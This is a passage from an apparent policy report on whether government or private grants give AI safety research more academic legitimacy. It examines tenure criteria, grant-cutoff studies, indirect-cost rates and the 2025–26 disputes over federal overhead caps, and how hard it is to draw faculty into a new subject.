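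The comparison probably understates the value of a prestigious private award, because the other scientists had also won private awards, such as Pew, Searle and Packard scholarships. Azoulay and colleagues measured only the extra attention HHMI brought over these lesser prizes. They did not compare it with a government award, so an equally selective public honor might have brought as much attention or more.

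They also showed that the effect of a name is easy to overestimate. When they compared papers written after appointment with papers by scientists who had similar records, the winners' papers received about 12 percent more citations. Requiring the papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of the difference. A study that counted citations to SLES winners' later papers would have the same problem, because an NSF grant also pays for students and experiments that can make those papers better.

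The citations may reflect greater attention rather than a higher opinion of the work. They are also citations to the scientists' own papers, so HHMI may have made the winners more respected without changing anyone's view of their subjects. The study is therefore better evidence about how a funder affects a scientist's reputation than about how it affects the reputation of a research topic.

### Public and disinterested funders in AI safety

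On balance, these studies suggest that readers trust a selective funder, public or private, that has no obvious stake in the result. They offer only weak evidence of a special advantage for government. The clearest effect in the experiments is distrust of a company that could profit from the findings. For AI safety, this makes a government grant a safer choice than a direct grant from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the studies offer much less evidence for choosing between a government grant and one from a foundation.

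HHMI is an imperfect model for Coefficient Giving. HHMI supports several areas of biomedicine, asks eminent scientists to choose the winners and does not depend on a particular theory of disease. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety because it believes advanced AI could be dangerous. A skeptic might therefore trust HHMI's judgment of a biologist more than Coefficient Giving's judgment of an alignment researcher, although both funders are private. A foundation could reduce this disadvantage by letting eminent computer scientists outside the field choose the winners, including some who doubt the danger, but they might reject projects its own staff considered important.

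Government funders differ in the same way. NSF resembles HHMI in its broad interests and its use of outside scientists. The results for the NIH label are therefore a better guide to SLES than to AI Forge or the Alignment Project, whose lead agencies have narrower missions.

To test whether a funder's name changes how research is judged, an experiment could give computer science professors identical summaries of an AI safety project with different funding statements. The statements could name NSF, Coefficient Giving using its own evaluators, Coefficient Giving using a panel of outside computer scientists, or no funder. If professors rated the NSF version above the outside-panel version, the government agency's name itself would have some value. If they rated those two equally, and both above the version with the foundation's own evaluators, independent review would better explain the higher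 ratings.

The experiment would need about 670 professors in each group, if each judged one summary, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one implied for the NIH label. Each group alone would be larger than the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which 524 machine learning researchers answered. Asking each professor to judge several projects would reduce the number needed, but it would also make the purpose of the study easier to guess.

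## How government and private grants count toward tenure and promotion

In the experiments on funding labels, readers judged a short description of a study. Professors deciding on tenure have letters from outside experts and years of the candidate's papers to consider, so a funder's name probably influences them less. Tenure is a permanent appointment that an American assistant professor usually has several years to earn, and those who fail normally have to leave the university. Candidates at research universities must generally excel in research, teaching and service, according to *Preparing for tenure at a research-intensive university* (Boyce and Aguilera, 2021), a guide for biomedical faculty.

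### How American universities decide tenure cases

A tenure case normally begins in the department, where the tenured professors discuss the candidate and vote. College and university committees then review the case, as do the dean and the provost, the university's chief academic officer. Southeast Missouri State University's computer science department wrote its *Criteria for Tenure and Promotion and Post-Professorial Merit* (2022) to guide the committees at all three levels.

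Much of the evidence comes from letters by researchers outside the university who know the candidate's field. In its 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association, the main association of North American computing departments, describes these letters as the primary direct way to assess a candidate's impact. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the association's current advice, recommends about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion. It also recommends that universities accept some letters from company and government laboratories, which would help AI safety candidates because many experts in the subject work at AI companies.

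Candidates can have some say in who writes their outside letters. Oregon State University's *EECS General Promotion and Tenure Manual* (2023) tells candidates in electrical engineering and computer science to submit six to eight outside references. An AI safety researcher can therefore suggest people who respect the subject, though a skeptical colleague may discount their praise for that reason.

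A grant pays for the students and experiments behind a candidate's papers, so it can improve the external review letters in a tenure or promotion case even if the letter writers don't know who funded the work. Committees may also see the grant as a sign of quality or future income, and administrators may prefer a federal grant if it covers more of the university's overhead.

The funder's name may matter most after the department has voted, when people from other fields review the case. According to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, Swarthmore College's computer science department sends the college's tenure committee *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), a short companion to the association's guidance, partly to explain how to evaluate conference papers. A chemist or historian who needs that explanation will struggle to judge a paper on deceptive AI models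 but has probably heard of NSF. Consistent with this, Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's new honor mattered more when readers had less other evidence of a paper's quality. But such committees might simply defer to the department, in which case the funder's name would matter little to them.

A new lecturer at a British university normally becomes permanent after a probation period, without a tenure vote, and applies separately for promotion. If she is refused promotion, she keeps her job and can apply again. An Alignment Project grant might therefore help a British lecturer become a professor sooner, whereas an NSF grant might help an American assistant professor keep her job. The harder competition in Britain often comes earlier, when researchers on short contracts apply for permanent posts.

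### Studies of written criteria

Most written promotion policies mention funding. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti et al., 2025) examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. Weighted by each country's number of researchers, 79 percent of the policies mentioned funding, 97 percent mentioned research outputs and 93 percent mentioned teaching. The study recorded only whether a policy mentioned a criterion, so a policy that required a grant counted the same as one that merely welcomed it.

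The study also found that, among the criteria, funding tended to appear with patents, commercialization and benefits to society, while awards tended to appear with publication counts or invited positions. This weakly suggests that universities see grants more as a practical achievement than as an honor.

The share was lower in biomedical science. Rice, Raffoul and colleagues (2020), in *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties*, randomly sampled 170 universities, of which 146 had biomedical faculties and 92 had usable guidelines. Of these guidelines, 67 percent mentioned grant funding, 95 percent mentioned peer-reviewed publications, and 48 percent mentioned national or international reputation. The two studies cover different ranks, subjects and countries, so the gap between 67 and 79 percent may mean little. Neither percentage separates public grants from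 private ones.

### The computing profession's own advice

The Computing Research Association gives grants a smaller role than these policies might suggest. Its 1999 memo based academic achievement on the impact of a person's ideas and did not mention grants. The current guidance, by Amato and colleagues, keeps that standard and discusses publications, software, datasets, patents and expert opinion as evidence of impact. It does not list grants as evidence of research quality.

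Money comes up mainly as part of a candidate's circumstances. Amato and colleagues encourage departments to tell letter writers about a candidate's resources and teaching load, and to consider adding expenses such as overhead and the cost of graduate students. The writers can then judge whether the candidate has done well with what she had. By that reasoning, a large grant can count slightly against her, because it makes the same set of papers look less impressive.

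In the companion document, Amato and colleagues write that grants and gifts from industry "can provide validation and research support". If the credential argument is right, one would expect them to say the same about federal grants. They don't, perhaps because they thought it too obvious to mention. One of the 11 authors works at Microsoft, and the association's members include companies, so this may not be a typical professor's view, but it shows that a leading professional body does not consider company money an embarrassment in a tenure file.

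The same document warns committees that funding is easier to get in some areas than in others, because some national priorities have few researchers. AI safety may become one of these areas if AI Forge and similar programs grow. A committee that heeded the warning would then give less credit for a government safety grant, because weaker applicants could win one more easily.

### Criteria at five universities

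Some universities ask specifically for peer-reviewed funding. The computer science department at the University of Kentucky (2024) considers outside funding an important measure of a research program's significance and requires candidates to show that they can attract "competitive and peer-reviewed" funding. One set of tenure standards at NC State University lists "external support through peer-reviewed proposals" as possible evidence of quality, alongside citations, patents and strong letters.

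A SLES grant meets this description, but a grant from Coefficient Giving might not if the committee doesn't accept the foundation's own evaluators as peers. If outside computer scientists reviewed the proposal, the candidate could say so in her file.

Other criteria treat different sources more alike. The University of Maine's *computer science department evaluation criteria* list government agencies, foundations and industry together as possible sources of outside funding, and give more weight to successful proposals than to declined ones. Lamar University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines and Expectations* (2024) gives computer science professors points for grants. External grants count twice as much as internal ones, and leading a grant counts twice as much as co-leading one. Points for size stop rising at $200,000, so a $250,000 foundation grant earns as many size points as an $800,000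 SLES award. This system rewards candidates for bringing in outside money but gives little weight to what a funder's choice suggests about them.

American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines Tenure Line* (2023) requires all candidates to show that they have applied for appropriate outside funding. The department explains that many programs fund few proposals and that even excellent research is harder to fund in some subfields. A program such as SLES can therefore help researchers it rejects, because it gives them somewhere suitable to apply. An open call from a private foundation could do the same.

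Five universities are too few to represent American computer science, and these five don't lead machine learning research. Departments also don't set these rules alone. At Ohio State, for example, the computer science faculty approved *Appointments, Promotion, and Tenure Criteria and Procedures* (2025) in June 2025, and the university's Office of Academic Affairs approved it in August.

Professors may also share beliefs about prestige that they never write into the criteria. *Fireside Friday, February 14, 2025 (On Grant Funding)* (2025), a historian's blog post, asserts that in most fields federal grants are "the most competitive and thus most prestigious". Many academics would probably agree, but the post offers no evidence. If a department's professors believe this, a foundation grant could count for less in their vote than a federal one, even where the written rules treat the two equally.

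### CAREER awards and Sloan fellowships

NSF's Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award is the clearest case of a federal grant that is also an honor. It is for professors who do not yet have tenure, and NSF has long described it as its most prestigious award for them. Applicants submit a proposal that combines research and teaching plans, and outside experts review it.

The head of the applicant's department must write a letter supporting the proposal. For a subject such as AI safety, this letter could matter even if the proposal fails, because the department has put its support for the work in writing. A later committee can still decide that the research was poor, but it would find it awkward to argue that the subject never belonged in the department.

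A CAREER award is also easier to interpret than a share of a larger project because it goes to one researcher. Several professors can share a SLES award, and a tenure committee may not know how much the youngest of them contributed. Lamar addresses this problem crudely by giving co-leaders half weight.

A private award, such as a Sloan Research Fellowship, can also be an honor. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives these fellowships to early-career scientists, including computer scientists, after other scholars nominate them and senior researchers review the candidates. A fellowship is worth much less than a typical CAREER grant and would not support a laboratory for long, so a department that celebrates one is responding mostly to the experts' choice of recipient, as with the HHMI appointments that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

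Neither award is specific to AI safety, which may help a candidate. If an assistant professor wins a CAREER award for interpretability research, her colleagues already know what the award means. It might help her tenure case more than a grant from a dedicated safety program, public or private, even if it did nothing for the standing of AI safety.

The CAREER and Sloan programs choose winners in different ways, and some of the strongest young professors win both, so comparing their winners' tenure rates would not show which funder's name is more valuable. It would be better to compare winners with applicants who only just lost.

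### Dutch applicants near the funding line

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed a €250,000 "Veni" grant from the Dutch national research council. The council ranked applicants by their review scores and funded everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly the same scores, so which of them won was largely a matter of luck.

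The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. They then checked who applied for and won the council's larger mid-career grant, and who was a full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years after the first competition.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
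| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The researchers also added up what each group received from four later grant programs, two Dutch and two European. The winners were about €40,000 ahead after four years and €180,000 ahead after eight, not counting the original €250,000. They had received more than twice as much later funding as the losers, mainly because they won more often. The size of each award was about the same.

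Part of the gap arose because many of the losers did not apply again. The percentages in the table allow a rough estimate of how large this part was. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25 percent of the earlier losers won one (10 ÷ 40), compared with about 44 percent of the earlier winners (26 ÷ 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25 percent success rate, their overall chance of winning would have been

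0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15.

That would have closed about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or 30 percent of the gap. Lowering the winners' application rate to 40 percent instead would have closed about 8 points, or 52 percent. So the difference in applications explains about a third to a half of the gap, if the extra applicants would have been about as successful as the others. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain why the losers applied less often.

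The rest of the gap might come from the first grant's value as a credential. Winners near the cutoff did not later publish more or get cited more than losers, so later reviewers were apparently not rewarding a better publication record. But Bol and colleagues acknowledge that the first grant could also have given winners time and resources to write a better second proposal. The same uncertainty applies to the professorships, since a university may promote someone because it respects her grant, because it wants her future grant income or because the money kept her in research.

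The study also doesn't show that the government's name mattered. All the applicants competed for the same public grant, so the results measure the value of winning it. A similarly well-known private grant might have had the same effect on careers.

### Larger and more recent studies

A larger study found a weaker effect near the funding cutoff. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examined 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26 percent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

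They also used a statistical model to estimate applicants' quality and to separate the decision to apply from the reviewers' judgment. For an applicant of average estimated quality, winning the first grant raised the chance of applying again within five years from 29 to 36 percent. But reviewers did not score earlier winners higher. The winners' scores were slightly lower, though that result depended on the assumptions and the funder.

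This finding weakens the credential argument, because reviewers choosing between researchers are the kind of people a credential should impress. But it doesn't refute the argument, because the model relies on a measure of quality that nobody can observe directly, and a university committee may respond to a grant differently from a panel of specialists. The result also suggests another way for grants to help a new field. If winning encourages young researchers to keep applying, any funder could help keep them in AI safety, whether or not its name impresses their departments.

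Evidence from Britain also suggests that winning a grant increases later research funding. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the last stage of a Medical Research Council competition for early-career researchers between 2006 and 2016. The 408 winners later raised more research money than comparable applicants who lost. The two groups showed no clear overall difference in publications or citations, although women who won received more citations than women who lost.

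Stavropoulou and Viney had no data on tenure or promotion. They also excluded 45 people who lost the council's competition but won an early-career award from another funder. This made the comparison between winners and losers cleaner, but some of the 45 may have had private awards, since the Wellcome Trust, a private charity, also funds early-career researchers. Following them separately would have been a small step toward comparing public and private funders.

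### Testing the claim in AI safety

None of these studies looked specifically at AI safety researchers. A study of tenure files could test the claim more directly by comparing publicly and privately funded candidates with similar papers and amounts of grant money. The first step would be to check whether outside letters mention funders at all. If they rarely do, a funder's name could still influence committees inside the university, but it would be hard to argue that it changes what experts in the field say.

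Such a study would need many candidates. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of candidates with private grants and 90 percent of those with federal grants got tenure, researchers would need about 200 candidates in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. SLES funded 11 projects in its first round, and only some of the professors on them would have been awaiting tenure. Vote counts would reveal more than final decisions, because they would show whether a candidate won tenure by one vote or unanimously.

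Tenure files would also miss assistant professors who left early or avoided AI safety because they feared the vote. A survey of letter writers and committee members would avoid some of these problems. Each person could assess the same fictional borderline candidate, with the grant coming from NSF in some versions and a private foundation in others.

Half the participants should assess a candidate in AI safety and half a candidate in an established subject such as computer vision. If NSF's name helped both candidates equally, it would be a useful credential for any young professor. If it helped the AI safety candidate more, that would be evidence that a government grant makes up for doubts about the subject.

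## What indirect-cost rules do to the appeal of each kind of grant

Government agencies usually pay much more than foundations do toward a university's indirect costs, also called overhead, which include buildings and staff. Two grants of the same size can therefore look alike on a CV but contribute very different amounts to overhead. This gives university administrators a reason to prefer government money, even if they have no opinion about AI safety.

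### How a university gets its rate

An American university that does much federal research negotiates its overhead rate with one federal agency on behalf of the rest. It works out from its accounts how much it spent on shared expenses that supported research. NSF's *Implementation of Standard 15% Indirect Cost Rate* (2025) gives examples such as building maintenance, wear on equipment, and staff in finance and compliance. The university then divides this sum by the direct costs of the research, such as salaries and travel:

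rate = indirect costs of research ÷ direct costs in the base.

Federal officials check a university's figures and agree on a percentage, which the university adds to the direct costs of its federal grants. Because the percentage applies only to direct costs, a 55 percent rate takes about 35 cents of each dollar awarded.

The usual federal base for calculating indirect costs, called modified total direct costs, leaves out equipment, tuition and most of the money that a university passes on to other institutions. These items can be expensive without creating much extra work for the university. The charity evaluator GiveWell also uses a modified base, which includes only the first $25,000 of each subgrant (*Policy on Indirect Costs*, 2023).

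The indirect-cost rate repays expenses that the university has documented, so it is not a profit margin. Federal rules cap the administrative part of the rate, so some universities spend more on research administration than they can recover. Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026), a law firm's summary of a case about these payments, notes that research institutions have relied on negotiated rates for decades.

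The indirect-cost rate reflects average costs, but one more grant may cost the university less than the average. If a professor already has an office and a laboratory with empty desks, her new grant may bring in more overhead than it adds in expenses that year. The university will eventually have to repair or replace the building, but until then a dean can reasonably see the overhead as money to spend.

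### What each funder pays

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10 percent of total direct costs and allows the main grantee no overhead on money it passes to others. Schmidt Sciences pays no indirect costs unless the award agreement expressly permits them, and then normally no more than 10 percent of the total award, according to its *FAQs*. Its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, which offered awards of up to $5 million or more, required indirect costs "at or below 10%".

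The two limits differ slightly. A $100 award with $10 of overhead would meet Schmidt Sciences' limit, but Coefficient Giving uses this same budget as an example of too much overhead, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90.

Private funders can also apply different terms within one program. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applies the 10 percent limit to projects that Schmidt Sciences funds.

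Low limits on indirect costs are common outside AI safety and effective altruism too. Carnegie Mellon University's list for faculty gives limits of 20 percent for the Ford Foundation, 10 percent for some Gates Foundation grants to American universities, and zero for two other foundations. One of those two, the Grable Foundation, will consider administrative expenses if the applicant lists and justifies them in the project budget. A foundation can therefore pay more than its limit suggests, because some costs that a federal grant covers through overhead may be listed as direct costs in a private grant.

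NSF set no special limit on indirect costs for SLES grants, so universities could charge their negotiated rates. It also prohibited universities from offering to pay part of a project's cost, which stopped rich ones from making their proposals look like better value. But the maximum awards included overhead. At a 55 percent rate applied to all direct costs, an $800,000 award left about $516,000 for research.

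This also affected Open Philanthropy's $5 million contribution to SLES. If all of it went to universities charging 55 percent, about $1.77 million paid for overhead, compared with about $455,000 under the foundation's current 10 percent limit. By letting NSF make the grants, the foundation would have given up about $1.3 million of direct research, and each dollar would have bought about 71 percent as much direct research as under that limit. If the contribution drew in new federal money, 71 percent is still well above the one quarter that the earlier calculation required for the contribution to be worthwhile.

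The overhead terms of AI Forge are less clear. In its request for information, DARPA asked universities how quickly they could sign subcontracts but did not mention indirect costs. According to GovSignals, Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The $1.5 million cap in the first cycle includes overhead, so a university charging 55 percent would have about $968,000 for direct costs, and one charging 10 percent would have about $1.36 million.

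British universities use a different system, full economic costing. The university estimates a project's full cost, including part of the professor's time, space and central services, and the funder pays a share. Public research councils normally pay less than the full cost, so a British university can lose money on a government grant too. If a project's full cost is £500,000 and the funder pays 80 percent, the university has to find the other £100,000.

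The share of research costs that the Alignment Project pays is uncertain. If it pays the full cost, a British finance office should prefer its awards to ordinary research council grants. If it pays only direct costs, its awards would resemble charity grants. One of the fund's donors, Schmidt Sciences, applies its overhead policy to "any contribution or funding it recommends from any source" and might have needed to agree an exception. The fund also supports researchers outside Britain, whose universities calculate their costs in other ways.

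### Why a university and its researcher can disagree

Consider a project at an American university with a 55 percent negotiated rate, and assume that every direct cost is in the base. If the funder covers $500,000 of direct costs and adds overhead, the university's share depends on the rate. If the funder instead fixes the whole award at $500,000, the overhead comes out of the researcher's budget:

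direct costs = total award ÷ (1 + rate).

| Overhead rate | Overhead added to $500,000 of direct costs | Researcher's budget in a $500,000 award | Overhead in a $500,000 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $275,000 | $323,000 | $177,000 |
| 15% | $75,000 | $435,000 | $65,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $455,000 | $45,000 |

When the funder adds overhead to a fixed research budget, the researcher can do the same work at any of these rates, but the university receives $225,000 more at 55 percent than at 10 percent. When the total award is fixed, the researcher has about $132,000 more to spend at 10 percent, and the university receives that much less overhead. This gives her a reason to apply to the foundation, although her dean has a reason to prefer NSF.

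This disagreement can arise even when the grants differ in size. A private award of $355,000 at 10 percent overhead would give the researcher as much to spend as a $500,000 federal award at 55 percent, but the private award would have to be about $1.95 million to give the university as much overhead. A private grant between those figures gives the researcher more to spend and the university less overhead. The range of real disagreement is probably narrower, because few deans care only about overhead, and a large private grant also pays for students and may produce good papers.

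The government's advantage also narrows if the project needs expensive equipment. Suppose $200,000 of the $500,000 in direct costs is for computer servers, which the federal base excludes. A 55 percent rate then brings the university $165,000 instead of $275,000. Coefficient Giving calculates its 10 percent on all the direct costs, so the university still gets $50,000 from it, and the government's advantage falls from $225,000 to $115,000. Renting the same computing power from a cloud company would normally keep the cost in the federal base.

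Schmidt Sciences lets applicants request access to its computing resources instead of money. This could be very valuable to a researcher who studies large models, but the university would collect no overhead, because there would be no payment to take a percentage of.

### The attempt to cap federal rates at 15 percent

In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would pay universities 15 percent for indirect costs, whatever rates they had negotiated. NIH (2025) reported that about $26 billion of its research spending in fiscal year 2023 went to direct costs and $9 billion to overhead, which is about 35 percent of direct costs. At 15 percent, overhead on the same research would have been at least $5 billion lower.

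NSF, the Department of Energy and the Defense Department announced similar caps. NSF applied its cap to new awards to universities from May 5, 2025, arguing that it would cut administrative work and leave a larger share of federal money for research. The argument has some merit. At 15 percent overhead instead of 55 percent, the $20 million SLES budget could have paid for about 35 percent more direct research, but the universities would still have had to find money for buildings.

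Courts blocked all four caps. A federal court vacated NSF's on June 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after it took effect. Another permanently enjoined NIH's in April 2025, and the First Circuit upheld that injunction on January 5, 2026. The First Circuit found that the cap violated both health department regulations and a condition that Congress had attached to the department's funding every year since 2018 (Venable, *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful*, 2026). Congress had rejected a proposed 10 percent cap at NIH during the first Trump administration (Harvard Magazine, *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*).

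The government did not take the NIH case to the Supreme Court, and it dropped its appeals in the other three. *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reports that negotiated rates did not change in 2025. The remaining litigation is over legal fees. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Defense Department to pay the Association of American Universities $450,447. According to National Law Review's *When Agencies Play Ostrich*, the department had copied a policy that courts had already blocked elsewhere, and it had not addressed those rulings. The department is appealing the fee award, Setty (2026) reported in October in *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case*.

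Congress has also limited changes to indirect-cost rates, and APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), compiled by an association of public universities, reproduces the relevant laws. For fiscal year 2026, Congress required NSF and the Defense Department to keep applying negotiated rates as they had in 2024, and prohibited them from spending money to change those rates. A separate defense law lets the Defense Department change its system only after it has worked with universities and others on a new model that lowers the rate for every institution.

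The universities' proposal, the Fiscal Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, would replace the current system with more detailed budgeting of an institution's research costs. Congress has told agencies to discuss the model but has not adopted it.

### The position in November 2026

The administration included the 15 percent cap in its fiscal year 2027 budget request. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November. Under both the House committee's bill and the Senate's draft, NSF would keep the negotiated rates of 2024. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 19 analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes the Senate's wording as a meaningful constraint on the White House. A temporary funding law expires on December 11, and the decision may pass to the new Congress, in which Democrats will have majorities in both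 chambers, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

The more immediate threat to federal overhead is a rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed in May 2026. The rule would not change negotiated rates, but it would require agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal", according to APLU's *Key Issues within OMB Uniform Guidance Revision Proposal* (2026). An executive order from August 2025 already contained the same preference. A high rate makes a federal grant more valuable to a university, but this preference could make the university slightly less likely to win one.

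OMB would also stop paying for some expenses. Three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), warned that this would reduce overhead payments even without a cap on the rate. Under the proposal, a grant could cover conference attendance only if the agency had approved it in the terms of the award. This would be a nuisance in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. APLU also notes that senior political appointees or their designees would review awards before agencies issued them, and could not routinely defer to peer reviewers' recommendations. The skeptical professor could then infer less about a project's quality from a federal grant.

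Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the rule before December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The Senate's bills would not extend that delay.

### What a lasting cap would change

A permanent 15 percent cap would remove most of the government's financial advantage. On $500,000 of direct costs, a university would receive $25,000 more overhead from NSF than from Coefficient Giving, instead of $225,000 more. With a fixed award of $500,000, the researcher would have only about $20,000 less to spend with NSF than with Coefficient Giving, so the university and the researcher would have much less reason to prefer different funders.

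A cap would also help show why universities value federal grants. If departments still preferred an NSF grant to a similar private one when both paid about the same overhead, the preference would have to come from something else, such as the peer review or the agency's name. If the preference disappeared, much of the apparent respect for public money may have been interest in the overhead.

Private funders might gain less than these figures imply. Federal overhead payments help maintain the buildings where researchers spend private grants, and a university that lost those payments might be less willing to accept foundation grants with 10 percent overhead. Foundations might then have to raise their limits or pay for more administration directly. Smaller institutions would probably suffer most. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, from the largest American teachers' union, points out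 that they have less access to endowments and donors to replace lost overhead. A cap could therefore leave AI safety research more concentrated at rich universities, whoever funded it.

### Whether overhead buys standing

Some universities reward researchers for bringing in overhead. At Valparaiso University, a small private university in Indiana, the *Grant Indirect Costs Policy* (2023) sends 40 percent of overhead to the dean or vice president responsible for the grant, and the researcher, department chair and dean can normally receive shares. A researcher who wants to charge less overhead than usual has to persuade two senior administrators that the case is exceptional. If they agree, all the overhead goes to the university's general fund and none to the researcher, chair or dean.

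The incentive could be substantial at a larger research university with the same rule. If a federal grant brought in $275,000 of overhead, the dean's office, the department and the researcher would share 40 percent of it, or $110,000. If a foundation's 10 percent limit counted as a reduction, they would get nothing from the $50,000 of overhead on a private grant for the same work. A chair who doubted that AI safety was a serious subject would still have a reason to welcome the federal grant, which in Suchman's terms is pragmatic acceptance.

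Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school treat the missing overhead on some grants as a shortfall to recover. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* requires a calculation of the shortfall even for some exempt projects. It exempts equipment bought with nonprofit grants, as well as fellowships and early-career awards, because these normally come with limits on overhead. An assistant professor can therefore accept a prestigious early-career award without a shortfall to recover. A foundation grant for her AI safety project might not be exempt, because the early-career exemption is for awards whose main purpose is to support faculty at that stage.

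These policies can make low-overhead grants less welcome, but they don't bar them. Carnegie Mellon publishes foundations' overhead limits, some of them zero, to help its faculty apply. Berkeley and the Montreal institute accepted millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. There is no well-known case of a university turning down an AI safety grant because it covered too little overhead, though outsiders would rarely hear of one. If a dean discouraged a researcher from applying, there would be no grant to turn down.

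The evidence that overhead improves a researcher's reputation among colleagues is weaker. Promotion criteria usually mention outside funding without giving extra credit for the overhead it carries. Early-career awards can be highly prestigious while paying little overhead, and Harvard treats that as normal in its exemption. Companies often pay a university's full rate when they sponsor research, yet the physicians in the experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues trusted company-funded trials least. A contract from an AI company would not impress a promotion committee more than a Sloan fellowship just because it paid more overhead.

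## Whether government grants bring established machine learning faculty into AI safety

A dean may welcome the overhead on a government safety grant, but a professor still has to want to do the work. A professor who has spent ten years on computer vision has students, code and a reputation in that subject, all of which lose some of their value if she leaves it. Evidence from medical research suggests that a grant of ordinary size rarely makes up for that loss.

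### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists respond to targeted calls from the NIH in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but in a targeted call it sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children, much as NSF did for safe learning-enabled systems.

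Myers needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call. He took the text of the call and the scientist's earlier publications and scored their similarity with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles:

similarity = Σ (weight of topic *j* in the call) × (weight of topic *j* in the publication).

A topic weighs more if a document mentions it often and less if it is common in medical research generally. Two documents that both discuss a rare virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss cancer.

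About 140,000 scientists could have answered these calls, and each had, on average, about a 1 in 1,800 chance of answering any given one. Similarity to a call's topic affected that chance much more than money did. When Myers adjusted for expected competition, a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) mattered roughly three to six times as much as a typical difference in the sum on offer. Most of the response came from scientists already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

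Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. In the abstract of his working paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the move "a qualitatively small difference". In his example, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to work next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV as on one against dengue. Moving from robot control to deception by language models is probably a bigger change.

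Winning a targeted grant temporarily changed what scientists worked on. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a general audience, compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. The comparison was possible because NIH panels judge proposals by scientific field while separate institutes fund them, so two equally good proposals could face different budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

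These figures may be too high for computer science. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can take her computers and much of her code to a new topic. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so the topics may have been ones that scientists tended to avoid. Most machine learning researchers, by contrast, already wanted more work on safety in 2019. But experiments on the largest AI models need a lot of computing power, and AI companies offer professors well-paid alternatives that few biologists had around 2004, when Myers's applicants were deciding.

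If the medical figures apply even roughly, SLES awards were too small to draw many people from distant subjects. The $800,000 maximum for an ordinary award comes to about $267,000 a year over three years, including overhead. A typical professor would have to value NSF's name at more than $700,000 a year to make up the difference. The program was more likely to attract people whose work was already close to the call.

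A small program only has to persuade the professors who are most willing to switch, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 980 of 1,000 eligible professors would want $1 million a year to change direction and the other 20 would do it for $200,000. A program with 20 awards could fill them all at $200,000 a year each. A program that tried to recruit hundreds would have to pay most of them $1 million a year, and the prestige of a public grant would matter more to its success.

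The move can also cost a researcher citations. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured how far each new paper moved from its author's previous work:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the journals cited.

The pivot score is 0 if a new paper cites the same mix of journals as the researcher's papers from the previous three years, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. Among 26 million papers, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were in the most-cited 5 percent for their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. Part of this gap could exist because weaker researchers pivot more, but a gap of about 4 percentage points remained when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. The gap appeared in 93 percent of the fields they studied and at every career stage.

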